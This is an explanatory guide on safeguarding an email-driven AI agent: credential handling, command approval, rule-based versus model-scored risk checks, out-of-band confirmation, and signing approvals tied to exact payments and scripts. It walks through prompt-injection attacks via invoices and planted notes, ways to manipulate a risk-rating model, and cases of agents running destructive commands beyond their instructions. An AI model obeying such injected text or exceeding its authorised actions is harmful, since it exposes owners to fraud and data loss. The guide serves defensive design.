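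An agent also rarely has a good reason to email anyone a password. If Dana needs one, she can open her password manager. The simplest rule is that the agent never reveals a secret to anyone, even if they confirm the request. The EU regulation requires payment providers to mask credentials on display, not to store them in plain text, and to ensure that no member of staff can read them when they pass between companies. A language model that reads strangers' email should have no more access to credentials than those staff.

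An attacker who can get the agent to use a key may still be able to obtain the key itself. He could ask the agent to send an authenticated request, which would contain the key, to a server he controls. The program that holds the keys should therefore attach each one only to requests to the service it belongs to. If a key is in a file or setting that the shell can read, one short command can print it, so the program and its keys, like the identity map, should be inaccessible from the shell. One-time codes and password-reset links are also secrets, so the agent should leave them out of its email summaries.

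### Why a command's name is a poor guide

Software can check the payee and amount in a payment call. But the effect of a shell command depends on the files on the machine, and the command's name may give very little indication of what it will do.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases where a coding agent ran exactly the command the user had asked for. In one, the user wanted to deploy a project by running `./tool`. The program deployed it but also overwrote a source file, leaving only a comment in place of the code. In the other, a database migration also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both commands.

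Dana's deployment script carries the same risk. The effect of a routine instruction like "Run the deploy script" depends on what the script contains when it runs. Someone can change that effect without changing the instruction by editing the script or by planting another program under a familiar name, as in the PATH attack. There are three common ways to deal with this.

The owner can write an **allowlist** of commands that the agent may run without asking. This is fast and predictable, and it works well for exact commands that only read information, but less well for commands that run other files. For example, `npm test` runs whatever a JavaScript project's configuration file specifies as its test, so anyone who can edit that file can choose what runs.

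Broad entries are less safe than narrow ones. For example, a rule that allows any command starting with "python" allows any program written in Python. According to claudefa.st, an unofficial guide, Claude Code drops such rules in auto mode for this reason. Narrow entries are tedious to maintain. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineering manager at Garner Health recalls curating command lists by hand and having the software reject commands that were joined together.

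Dana could allow one script by its full path and store a hash of its contents, so the software refuses to run an edited version. The hash wouldn't cover other files the script loads.

**Sandboxed runs.** A sandbox is an isolated environment where a command can't damage the real system. The system in *Shall We Approve?* runs the command there first and gives an automated approver a report of its effects. In the migration case, the approver blocked the command because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. The sandbox added about half a second for each allowed command and 1.5 seconds for each blocked one. The reports had a median size of 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record of what the command did, so a person could plausibly read one too.

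A trial run can miss a malicious program that detects the sandbox and behaves well in it. A sandbox without network access can't show what a script would do to a live server, but one with access may let the damage happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance because each new capability needs its own configuration.

**Always asking** needs almost no configuration and covers commands that nobody foresaw. But Dana has to understand what she's approving, and she wouldn't learn about the overwritten source file from a prompt that shows only `./tool`.

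For Dana, it seems best to let the agent run a few exact, read-only commands freely and try other commands in a sandbox. It should show her the report and ask her before anything changes the live server. Her deployment script changes the live server every time, so it always needs confirmation.

### Rules for each kind of action

The table applies the criteria to orders in a verified email from Dana. The software should check the last column first, then the first column of permissions, and ask about everything else. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* recommends the same order, with deny rules first, allow rules second and a human last, so that any call the rules don't cover goes to a person.

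| Action | No confirmation | Confirmation | Not by email at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Known payee, unchanged account, within both limits | New payee, changed account, or over a limit | Changing the limits |
| Credentials | Use for an action that needs no confirmation | Use for an action that needs it | Revealing a secret |
| Shell commands | Exact, read-only commands on the list | Anything that changes a live system | Disabling the sandbox |
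| Deletion | Moving a few files to the trash | Permanent deletion, or many files at once | Deleting backups or logs |
| Outgoing mail | Replies to known contacts | New recipients, or attached internal files | Sending secrets |
| Identity map and the agent's permissions | Nothing | Removing a person or a permission | Adding a person or a permission |

Backups are in the last column because deleting them makes other deletions irreversible. For email, the software should check every address on the message, since a reply to a known contact can also be copied to a stranger.

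Dana should add people and permissions herself in the control panel, with a fresh second factor, because one such change can remove the need for all later confirmations. Claude Code has a related safeguard. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file can't switch on auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks, so someone who gets a programmer to open a malicious project can't use that file to loosen the agent's restrictions.

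*Control 1.23*, part of a set of security controls for AI agents at financial firms, uses similar categories. It calls for authentication within the previous 15 minutes for payments, 30 minutes for data exports, calls to external services and configuration changes, and an hour for sensitive queries. These windows are convenient for an employee working through a list, but they don't suit an agent that takes instructions by email, because each confirmation should count only for the request that prompted it.

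### Fixed rules or a risk score

Code can apply a table like this one, or a model can estimate the risk of each action. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends code, mainly because a model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent can be manipulated into rating a dangerous request as low-risk. A model's rating can be an optional input, but fixed rules should check it. AWS's baseline lets agents read data freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter requirements for payments, deletion and external mail.

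AWS also advises restricting standing grants, which are approvals that cover later, similar actions. Each grant should be limited to a specific command, pattern of parameters or resource, and the riskiest operations should either be ineligible or need regular re-confirmation. For example, a grant for "payments of up to 300 USD to this supplier's account" would be acceptable, but a grant for "payments" would be too broad because it removes human oversight from the whole category. All of this is advice from a cloud provider, without measurements of how well it works.

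The drawback of fixed rules is that somebody has to write them in advance. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks her agent to refund Bob 1,500 USD. A note planted in her transaction history tells the agent to send the same amount to Eve. Both payments use the same tool, so a general rule about that tool can't allow one and block the other without a list of legitimate payees. Dana has a few dozen suppliers and can keep such a list. An agent that books travel, shops and manages software projects would need far more rules.

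*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes using a language model to judge each task's risk. Each tool has a fixed risk score, and in the simplest version a task gets the highest score among the tools it needs. The model also estimates its own uncertainty, from 0 to 1. A human reviews the task if risk exceeds 8.0 or uncertainty exceeds 0.6, the thresholds in the paper's example. A plan to change a firewall has a risk score of 9.5 and goes to a person, while posting a daily count of sales leads scores 3.0 and goes ahead.

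This approach is attractive because it can handle tasks nobody foresaw. But Fleming and colleagues present only a design, with no experiments, and they leave both prompt injection and the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates to future work. Those gaps are big because a well-written fraud looks like an ordinary request, so the model may be both confident and wrong.

MetaPermit combines a model's judgment with fixed rules. For each tool call, the model answers five multiple-choice questions: whether the user wants an action, whether the goal is clear, whether the risk is high, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the arguments follow from the request. The rules then turn the answers into "allow" or "deny", with "deny" as the default for any combination they don't cover.

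With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 26.49% to zero, but the share of users' tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 62.37% to 50.13%. Most of the loss came from open-ended work such as shopping, where completion fell from 45% to 9%. On a smaller sample, Ma and colleagues also compared MetaPermit with having the same model give a verdict directly. Both methods blocked nearly all attacks, but the agent completed 29.25% of tasks with MetaPermit and 12.75% with direct verdicts.

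Two further tests are relevant to Dana. Ma and colleagues first ran 50 queries 20 times each on another model, MiniMax-M2.7. MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% when the model gave a verdict directly, so its verdicts still varied between runs for most queries. They then presented 95 malicious calls along with text that revealed the rules and told the model how to answer. MetaPermit blocked all 95, but the text changed the answer about risk to a permissive one in 16.8% of cases, more than for any other question. This supports AWS's warning about risk ratings.

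MetaPermit also treats the user's request as genuine. If a thief with access to Dana's mailbox orders a payment to his own account, the tool and the arguments match the request. The rules allow a clear, matching request even when the risk is high, so the payment would probably go through. MetaPermit could help when Dana forwards a supplier's email that contains a hidden instruction, if the software can separate her words from the supplier's.

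Classifiers in real products are more convenient but still miss some actions they should block. In Anthropic's own evaluation of auto mode, reposted by gu-log (2026), the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though that sample is small, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Even a 5.7% miss rate is too high if the classifier is the only barrier in front of a credential, because an attacker can try again.

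Banks use risk scores too, but under conditions that Dana can't meet. The EU regulation lets a provider skip strong authentication for a payment that its scoring system rates as low-risk, as long as the provider's measured fraud rate stays low enough. For credit transfers of up to 500 EUR, the limit is 0.005% of the value transferred. Auditors review the method and the fraud rates at least once a year, and a provider must stop using the exemption after two consecutive quarters above the limit. A bank with millions of payments can detect when its scores stop working, but Dana might find out only from one large loss.

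For a small company whose agent does a handful of things, fixed rules should therefore decide which actions need confirmation, and a model's score should only add confirmations. The worst result of a bad score is then an unnecessary prompt. Scores make more sense for an organization with varied tasks and enough volume to measure scoring errors, at least for low-stakes actions that are easy to undo. Dana's payment to a new account and her deployment script don't qualify, so the agent has to ask her about both, however harmless a model rates them.

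## Which confirmation routes are separate from the agent

The agent has to ask Dana about the payment and the deployment script, and asking is useful only if nobody else can answer for her. If the agent emails the question, a thief with access to her mailbox can answer it. If the question appears on her laptop, the agent may be able to answer it itself, possibly while following an instruction hidden in an invoice.

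### A test for separateness

A route is out-of-band only if neither the attacker who sent the instruction nor the agent, using its own accounts, can read or answer the confirmation request. The agent's access matters because an attacker who steers the agent through prompt injection can use everything the agent can open.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, similarly call an approval a second factor only if someone who has compromised the agent still can't produce it. They assume this attacker can use the agent's tools, its chat with the owner, the computer it runs on and any credentials stored there. A passkey is a private key that a person's device uses to sign a server's challenge under the WebAuthn standard. If Dana's passkey is on the agent's computer, it is still something she has, but by this criterion it isn't independent of the agent.

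Designers of two-factor logins usually assumed that the user's own computer was safe. *Sound-Proof* (2015), which describes a login method based on ambient sound, does not consider attackers who control that computer, because they could hijack the session and so defeat any second factor. An agent on Dana's laptop already controls part of it, with her permission.

Phones have also become less separate from computers. In *How Anywhere Computing Just Killed Your Phone-Based Two-Factor Authentication* (2017), Konoth and van der Veen showed that malware in a PC's browser could use features that synchronize the PC with a phone to obtain one-time passwords sent to the phone. An agent working in a browser that displays Dana's text messages could read such passwords without malware.

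Dana can apply the test by listing what the agent can open:

- Her own inbox, if she lets the agent summarize it. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, confirmed in tests that a code sent to an inbox the agent can read does not show that a person approved.
- Accounts that she can recover by email. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava warns that an agent with inbox access could reset the passwords for other accounts. He co-founded an identity security company, so he has an interest in the subject, but the point follows from how password resets work.
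- Browser sessions, which may include web versions of her chat services and her account with the phone company.
- Phone notifications, if her phone copies them to the computer.
- Her password manager, which may contain passkeys and the secrets behind authenticator-app codes.
- The server where the agent has a shell. If the program that asks for approval also runs there, the agent might be able to change its records and skip the question.

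She should go through the list again whenever the agent gets a new tool. For example, an emailed code might pass the test now but fail it after she connects her inbox to the agent.

### What the US standard requires

SP 800-63B, a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard by Temoshok and colleagues, sets rules for out-of-band devices. The rules are for people logging in to online services, so Dana doesn't have to follow them, but most make sense for an agent too.

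The device must have its own channel to the system that checks the answer. Both channels may end on the same device, as long as the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the person's participation. Dana can therefore read her email and receive a confirmation request on one phone. This condition fails if an agent can read both the email and the request.

The standard bans email for out-of-band authentication because a password alone may be enough to open a mailbox, and an attacker may intercept the message in transit or redirect it by tampering with DNS. The ban doesn't cover emails that check a new address or deliver an account-recovery code, since the standard doesn't treat those as authentication.

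NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* still allows text messages and voice calls over the public telephone network, but they are the only method it classifies as "restricted". An organization that uses them has to offer an unrestricted alternative, explain the risks to users, and have a plan for replacing them. Before sending a code, it should also check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change or a number moved to another carrier.

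A code must have at least six random digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. The system must also limit wrong guesses, normally to at most 100 in a row. With a six-digit code, 100 guesses give an attacker a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it right. Asking for a new code must not reset the count. Otherwise, an attacker who triggered 10,000 confirmation requests and made 100 guesses at each would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one right.

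Push approvals also require the person to transfer a secret from one channel to the other, for example by reading a number on the computer and typing it into the phone. Tapping "approve" isn't enough. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the 2025 edition also disallowed designs in which the person only compares two secrets, because people might approve without comparing them.

The same edition dropped the ban on internet phone numbers. That may be reasonable for ordinary logins, but it makes the test harder for an agent's owner to pass, because messages to an internet number usually also appear in an online account that the agent's browser may be signed in to.

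### Ten routes compared

| Route | What travels where | What a valid answer proves | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes in the same thread | Question and answer by email | Someone can write as Dana | Anyone who can write in the thread |
| Random code to the address on file | Code to Dana's mailbox, then back in her reply | Someone can read Dana's mail | A hijacked mailbox, or an agent that can read it |
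| Text message | Code to her phone number, then to the approval page | Someone receives her texts | A stolen number, or texts copied to a computer |
| Authenticator-app code | Code from the app to the approval page | Someone has the app's secret | A copy of the secret, or a fake page that relays the code |
| Push approval | Request to an app, answer back from it | Someone can use the app | A careless tap, or notifications the agent can answer |
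| Passkey on the agent's computer | Challenge to that computer, signature back | Someone or something used the key there | Control of the computer |
| Passkey on a phone | Challenge to the phone, signature back | Someone unlocked the key on the phone | A synced copy elsewhere, or a compromised phone |
| Security key without a screen | Challenge through a computer to the key, signature back | Someone touched the key | A touch that Dana meant for another request |
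| Hardware device with a screen | Order details to the device, signature back | Someone pressed the button after the device displayed them | Approving without reading, or details the device can't display |
| Call to a known number | Question and answer by voice | Someone at that number said yes | A stolen number, or an imitated voice |

Each row uses the word "someone" because no route proves that the person was Dana. A fingerprint or PIN on the device narrows down who it could have been.

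### Confirmation by email

A "yes" in the same email thread is the weakest form of confirmation. An attacker can easily guess the expected answer, so he can send the order and a "yes, go ahead" one minute apart without seeing the question. Requiring the reply to pass DMARC stops a simple forgery, but anyone who got the order past DMARC can probably do the same with the reply. Checking a possibly stolen account by asking for confirmation through that same account, as two agents did on Discord in the study by Shapira and colleagues, has the same weakness.

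A random code is better because the person answering must have read the question. Mailing-list software has worked this way for decades. *Command confirmation request (7F3C56)* (1996), a message from a LISTSERV mailing-list server, asks a new subscriber to reply before the subscription takes effect. Its stated purpose is to check that the address is reachable. L-Soft, which makes LISTSERV, also recommends the procedure as protection against forged subscription requests. In the University of Hawaii's *What is the "OK" Confirmation?*, every request has a different code, and the user has 48 hours to confirm.

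For Dana's order, the procedure could go like this:

1. The software saves the order and generates a code for each risky action, one for the payment and one for the script.
2. It sends the codes to dana@example.com, which it takes from the identity map. It ignores any reply address in the order, because a forger could have put his own there.
3. Dana replies with the code for each action she wants.
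4. The software checks the reply before the model sees it. The reply must pass DMARC and contain an unused, unexpired code for that action.

The software should send the codes from an account the agent can't open. Otherwise, the agent could find copies in its own sent mail.

Emailing a confirmation code to Dana stops a forger who can't read her mail. The DMARC check already catches most forgeries of her address, so the code mainly helps against attacks that DMARC misses. For example, a supplier who replays an old signed order doesn't receive the new code, and neither does a colleague who puts Dana's address in his From header.

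It fails if someone has hijacked her mailbox, because the thief can read the codes and reply with them.

The result is less certain if Dana forwarded the supplier's email without noticing the line about the script. She then gets a code for a deployment she doesn't remember ordering. If the software had sent one code for the whole email, she might have assumed it was for the invoice.

The code should also go to a mailbox that only one person reads. Kansas State University's *Command confirmation request (0931FCEA)* (2024), which concerns a password command, appeared in a public mailing-list archive with its confirmation link. The link was valid for 48 hours, so anyone who saw it in that time may have been able to use it. A shared address such as accounts@example.com poses a similar but smaller risk.

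The random-code reply is a sensible minimum for moderate-risk actions, such as replying to a new contact. It isn't enough for a payment of 4,800 USD to a new account, because a hijacked mailbox is one of the main dangers and whoever controls the mailbox can send back the code.

### Codes on a phone

If the code arrives by text message and Dana types it into an approval page, a thief who has only her email password doesn't see it. She shouldn't email the code back, because the thief could read it and might use it before the software receives her reply. She should also turn off message previews on her locked screen, since NIST advises against showing codes on a locked device.

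The mailbox and the phone number are not fully independent, because a texted code can sometimes reset the email password. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) reports that most email providers, including Google and NetEase, could be attacked this way. Some providers have probably tightened their rules since then, but Dana should check hers. If a text message can reset her email password, a thief who takes over her phone number can get into her mailbox, send the order and receive the code that confirms it.

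An authenticator app doesn't use the phone network, so taking over Dana's phone number doesn't help an attacker. During setup, the app and the checking system store the same secret. Each then calculates a short code from the secret and the current time or a counter. NIST's rules require time-based codes to change at least every two minutes.

Kodathala and colleagues point out that a secret used to generate confirmation codes gives no independence from the agent if the agent can read it. Many people keep these secrets in a password manager so that it can fill in the codes for them. The system that checks the codes also needs a copy of the secret, which is another reason to keep that system off the server where the agent has a shell.

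NIST doesn't consider a method phishing-resistant if a person has to type in a code. A fake approval page can collect the code from Dana and immediately pass it to the real page. An attacker who obtains the code can also use it to confirm a different order.

### Push approvals

In a push approval, an app on Dana's phone shows the request and sends back her answer over an encrypted connection. It's quick, but Dana can easily approve by reflex, especially if the requests keep coming.

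NIST's rule about carrying a secret from one channel to another helps with this. The software could email Dana a number and have her type it into the app. A thief with access to her mailbox can read the number but can't type it on her phone. Dana has to open her email to find the number, and she may notice an order there that she didn't write. If the thief has deleted the email with the number, Dana can't approve the order.

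Developers should check where a "push" service sends its requests. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* describes an approval protocol that notifies the user by push notification, email or text message. The software behaves the same way in each case, but if the message goes to Dana's inbox, a thief with access to that inbox may be able to approve his own order. A push notification may not be separate from the agent either, if her phone copies it to the agent's computer with a working "approve" button.

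### Passkeys and security keys

A passkey resists phishing because it works only with the website that registered it, so a fake approval page can't obtain a usable signature. Whether the passkey is separate from the agent depends on where the key is stored and what is needed to use it.

When the key is used on the agent's computer, the weak point is the gesture that unlocks it. NIST wants the authenticator to require a deliberate response to each request, so that malware can't use it without the person's knowledge. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard can click a button in a software dialog, but it can't touch a fingerprint sensor. Face recognition falls between the two, because NIST notes that a camera may capture a face while the person is using the device for something else, and Dana could easily be looking at her laptop while the agent works on it. Even with a fingerprint sensor,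 an attacker who controls the computer may be able to show her one request and submit another.

Kodathala and colleagues tested confirmations using simulations and language models instead of human approvers. They found that a second device added nothing measurable to a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. This suggests that a well-protected prompt on the same machine can be good enough for some agents, without extra hardware. But the prompt they tested relied on trusted software to display it, and they acknowledge that the confirmation is no longer independent if someone compromises the computer. Dana's agent can run shell commands, so if it runs on her own laptop, she shouldn't assume that the prompt stays protected.

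A passkey on her phone avoids most of this. She can open the approval page on the phone and unlock the passkey with a fingerprint. If the page is on a computer, she can scan a QR code, and the two devices use a short-range wireless signal to check that they are near each other. This check makes it harder for a distant attacker to connect his own computer to her phone. NIST's limit for the signal is 240 meters, based on the maximum expected range of Bluetooth.

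Many passkeys sync through a cloud account, so if the agent's computer is signed in to the same account, it may have a copy of the key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) recommends device-bound passkeys, which stay on one device, for people who approve an agent's actions. In that design, high-risk requests go to the person's own authenticator, which can be on a different device, so the procedure is the same whether the agent runs on a laptop or in the cloud. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

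A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly. Software on the computer can't copy the private key inside it, and Dana has to touch it to produce a signature. If the device has no screen, though, she can't tell which request she is approving. If a login prompt and a payment request arrive together, she may touch the device for the wrong one. She also needs to protect it with a PIN or fingerprint, or anyone who picks it up can use it.

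Some hardware devices, such as the card readers that some banks issue, have their own screen and buttons. The device displays the payee and amount, so Dana doesn't have to trust the computer's screen. This works well for payments, which have only a few details, but a deployment script is harder to display on a four-line screen.

### A call to a known number

An automated call that reads Dana a code has much the same weaknesses as a text message, and NIST restricts both. If the bookkeeper instead phones her and asks whether she wants to pay a new supplier 4,800 USD, Dana can ask questions, and a thief who only has her mailbox can't answer the phone.

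The bookkeeper should call Dana at the number in the identity map, and shouldn't rely too much on recognizing her voice. NIST bars voice comparison as a biometric check, and software can now imitate a person's voice from recordings. Calling back doesn't help if a thief has moved Dana's number to his own phone. A call also isn't separate from the agent if the agent answers Dana's phone for her, as some assistants can.

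Calls are too slow for everyday use, but they are a useful extra check on large payments to new accounts. Dana's best choice for most confirmations is probably a device-bound passkey on a phone the agent can't access, with the approval page on a separate machine.

### Enrolment

An attacker who can register his own phone as Dana's doesn't need access to hers. NIST therefore requires a person to log in before adding a new device, generally at the highest level the account allows or the level at which the device will be used, whichever is lower. The service must then notify the account holder through a channel that wasn't used to register the device, and it must support at least two notification addresses.

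When the new device isn't the one where the person is logged in, a code has to link the two. The code works once, for at most ten minutes, and must not be sent by email. A QR code on a page where the person is already logged in is safer than a typed code because it usually contains the real service's address, so the person is less likely to enter the code on a fake site.

Dana should register her phone in person when she sets up the agent, before she gives it the payment credential. She should use the control panel for later changes, as she should for additions to the identity map.

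### Lost devices and fallback methods

Many login pages have a link for people who don't have their phone with them. If that link sends a code to Dana's mailbox, the thief will use it to get around her passkey.

For illustration, suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating the passkey and a 1 in 100 chance of getting into the mailbox. If the software accepts either method and the two attacks are independent, the attacker's chance of getting through is 1 − (0.9999 × 0.99), or about 1.01%, almost the same as for the mailbox alone. A stronger passkey would hardly change that risk, but removing the email fallback would reduce it about a hundredfold.

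NIST does allow recovery codes by email, text message, phone or post. Email recovery may be acceptable for an ordinary account, but here the agent already takes orders from that mailbox. Dana has better options:

- A second security key in the office safe. NIST encourages people to have at least two means of authentication. NIST's *Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, which accompanied an earlier edition, acknowledges that each additional one gives attackers another target. But it also makes recovery rarer, and a rare procedure can be slower and stricter.
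- A printed recovery code with at least 64 random bits, which is far too many to guess. It works once, and the software then issues a new one. A photo of it in a cloud folder that the agent can open would defeat the purpose.
- A recovery contact, someone she trusts to receive a code on her behalf. The bookkeeper could do this, but should pass on the code only in person or after speaking to Dana on a known number.

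Reporting a lost phone should be much easier than registering a new one. NIST presumes that someone else has the lost device, and it lets the owner report the loss with a single authentication factor. It also notes that leaving a compromised device active usually does more harm than blocking a good one by mistake. A verified email from Dana could therefore be enough to suspend her phone. Someone who had broken into her email account could misuse this to block her approvals for a while, but couldn't approve anything himself.

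Suppose she leaves the phone on the train on the day the invoice arrives. She borrows a laptop and emails the agent to suspend the phone, and the software keeps the payment as a draft. At the office, she takes the backup key from the safe, registers a new phone and confirms the order. If the supplier can't wait that long, she can log in to the payment service and pay the invoice herself.

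## Tying the approval to the exact action

Suppose Dana approves the 4,800 USD payment with a passkey on her phone, which the agent can't reach. The signature proves that someone unlocked the key and agreed to something. If the account number or the amount can still change between her approval and the payment, her approval may authorize a transfer she never saw. EU payment law has a rule against this, and the same idea works for an agent's tool calls.

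### Dynamic linking

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which also contains the exemptions for small payments, requires dynamic linking for online payments. Dynamic linking ties an approval to one exact transaction. When a payer authenticates, the process produces an authentication code, and four conditions apply to it:

1. The payer is aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
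3. The payment provider accepts the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The provider must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen against tampering from start to finish. It may accept each code only once and must block further attempts after at most five failures in a row. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technique. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the payer's device doesn't have to calculate the code.

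The regulation's rule for batch payments is too loose for an agent. If a payer approves several payments as a batch, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees. Suppose Dana approves 4,800 USD for a new supplier and 200 USD for an old one. Read literally, the rule would allow someone to swap the two amounts, because the total and the payees would stay the same. Her agent's software should tie the approval to the amount for each payee.

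### What a one-time code leaves out

The code from an authenticator app doesn't depend on the payment, but a linked code does:

```
plain code   =  F(secret, time)
linked code  =  F(secret, time, amount, payee)
```

An attacker can therefore show Dana a fake approval page for 4,800 USD, then submit Dana's plain code with an order for 48,000 USD to the attacker's account, and the checking system will approve it. With a linked code, the system would include the 48,000 USD and the attacker's account in its calculation, and the result would not match Dana's code.

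A random code can also be tied to one payment if the software stores the two together and accepts the code for no other payment. The emailed codes in the previous section worked this way, with one for the payment and one for the script. But the link exists only in the software's records, so anyone who can edit them can move the code to another payment. If Dana's device signs the payment details, an edited record would no longer match the signature. Her accountant could also check the signature a year later with her public key.

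### From a tool call to a signature

The program that asks for Dana's approval should run on a machine the agent can't reach, and it should also be the program that executes the approved call. Several designs from 2026 follow roughly the same procedure, including the one that Kodathala and colleagues built for their tests:

1. The program normalizes the arguments, so that different spellings of one value become identical.
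2. It writes the call in a canonical form, a fixed layout in which the same values always produce the same text.
3. It saves this record and hashes it.
4. It combines the hash with a request number, a random value and an expiry time, and turns the result into a challenge.
5. It shows Dana an approval card, and her passkey signs the challenge.
6. It verifies the signature with her public key and checks that the challenge matches the saved record.
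7. It marks the approval as used.
8. It runs the saved call.

**Normalizing.** A model might write "4,800.00 USD" in one call and "USD 4800" in the next, or put spaces in the account number. These variants mean the same thing but have different hashes. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a checkpoint between agents and the systems they act on, bases its decisions on canonical descriptions of actions, so that identical actions get the same decision under the same policy and conditions.

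The program should treat two spellings as the same only if the tool does. On Linux, for example, Deploy.sh and deploy.sh can be two different files, so converting names to lower case would give both the same record. The program should also refuse any argument it doesn't recognize. If it left the argument out of the record but passed it on to the payment service, Dana's signature wouldn't cover it.

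**Canonical form.** Tool calls are usually sent as JSON, a text format that can lay out the same data in many ways. The specification RFC 8785 (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) sets a single layout. It sorts the field names, removes the spaces between elements, and prescribes how to write numbers and text. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a proposal for signed records of agents' actions, uses this layout so that programs written in different languages calculate the same hash.

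RFC 8785 keeps lists in their original order, so the *Acta* proposal sorts its list of required permissions first. Sorting would be wrong for the arguments of a shell command, because their order affects what the command does. RFC 8785 also uses a number format that is exact for whole numbers only up to about 16 digits. Two 17-digit account numbers that differ only in the last digit could be rounded to the same value and get the same hash. Account numbers should therefore be written as text, and amounts in whole cents.

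The choice of fields matters as much as their format. The hash in the *Acta* proposal covers the agent, the type of action, its scope and the time. Those fields are enough to match two records of the same event, but they don't include a payee or an amount, so the hash would be too vague for Dana's approval.

A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits. An attacker who writes the invoice may be able to choose both a harmless version and a harmful one, so he would succeed if he found *any* two records with the same hash. That would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than anyone can make.

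### The payment of 4,800 USD

After normalization, the canonical record of Dana's payment might look like this. The line breaks are only for the printed page, since the real record is a single line:

```
{"account":"4417123456","amount_cents":480000,
"bank_code":"012345678","currency":"USD","message":"m-4821",
"payee":"Supplier Ltd","reference":"INV-2041",
"tool":"send_payment"}
```

The "message" field links the payment to the software's record of Dana's email. The program then calculates two hashes:

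```
h = SHA-256(the record above)

c = SHA-256({"expires":"2026-10-07T09:27:00Z","hash":"<h>",
             "nonce":"<128 random bits>",
             "purpose":"approve-action","request":"r-118"})
```

The program sends *c* to Dana's phone as the challenge. In an ordinary login, the challenge is just a random number, but here it also depends on every character of the payment record. The "purpose" field keeps the program from accepting Dana's signature for a control panel login as a payment approval. The passkey signs data that include the challenge and the address of the website requesting the signature, so the program can also check that the request came from the real approval page.

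Now suppose that someone changes the last digit of the account number after Dana has approved:

| | What Dana approved | What the program is about to run |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 4417123456 | 4417123457 |
| Hash of the record | *h*₁ | *h*₂, which looks nothing like *h*₁ |
| Challenge | *c*₁, calculated from *h*₁ | *c*₂, calculated from *h*₂ |
| Dana's signature | Covers *c*₁ | Doesn't cover *c*₂, so verification fails |

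The program refuses to pay. If the new number is a genuine correction, Dana has to see a new card and sign again.

The signature can't show whether the account number was right in the first place. If a fraudster put his own number on the invoice before Dana forwarded it, the record, the card and the signature all contain that number, and every check passes. Dana has to catch that herself, for instance by calling the supplier.

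After Dana approves, the agent also shouldn't resend the payment details. It should send only the request number, r-118, and the program then runs the record it saved. Otherwise one component might check one copy of the details while another executes a different copy, just as a mail server and a mail program can read different From headers.

### The random value, the expiry and single use

Lecture slides on authorization from UT Austin include a short program that ties an approval to the SHA-256 hash of the intended action. The approval also includes 16 random bytes, which the program accepts only once, and expires after 15 minutes. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, similarly has the approver sign the hash of the action, a reference to the policy that applies, the identity of whoever started the action, a random value and an expiry time.

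The **random value** prevents anyone from collecting signatures in advance. The request number already makes each challenge different, but an attacker can guess that r-119 comes after r-118. If he had Dana's unlocked phone and her PIN for a minute, he could use them to sign a payment to himself under next week's request number. He can't do this if the challenge must also contain 128 random bits that the program hasn't generated yet.

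The **expiry** matters when something delays the action. Suppose the payment service is down when Dana approves, and she pays the invoice by hand that afternoon. Without an expiry, the agent could still pay it again three weeks later. Dana may not be able to answer within fifteen minutes if she is in a meeting, so the program could give her an hour to respond but require the payment to start within a minute of her approval.

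For an approval to be **single use**, the program that executes the call must record that the approval has been used. The signature can't show this, because a copy looks the same as the original. In the August version of the same IETF draft, the bundle of signed evidence deliberately contains no claim that the action has taken place, and a receipt is described as "evidence, not authorization".

Before it pays, the program should change the status of request r-118 from "approved" to "used" in a single database operation, so that two parallel runs can't both find it unused. If it paid first and crashed before updating the status, it might pay again after a restart.

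If the program crashes just *after* the update, the approval is used up, but nobody knows whether the payment went out. Many payment services let the caller attach a unique key to each request and ignore a second request with the same key. If the program uses r-118 as that key, it can repeat the request without the risk of paying twice.

### The deployment script

The payment record contains everything that determines where the money goes. Recording only the command isn't enough for the deployment, because someone could edit the script after Dana's approval without changing the record.

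The record therefore needs hashes of the contents:

```
{"argv":["/bin/sh","/srv/tools/deploy.sh","v2.8"],
"host":"live-1","message":"m-4821",
"release_sha256":"<hash of the v2.8 archive>",
"script_sha256":"<hash of deploy.sh>","tool":"run_command"}
```

The first hash covers the new version of the product, packed into one archive, and the second covers the script that installs it. The program hashes both files again just before it runs the command. If someone has changed a single character in either file, the program stops.

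An attacker who can use the agent's shell might still replace the script in the short time between the check and the run. To prevent this, the program can copy both files to a folder that the agent can't write to, hash the copies, show Dana a card based on them, and run those copies. This also handles a path that is really a link to another file, because the program hashes and runs whatever it copied.

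The script may also load files that the hashes don't cover. Dana's engineers can reduce this problem by putting any packages the script needs in the archive, using full paths for other programs, and running it with fixed environment settings.

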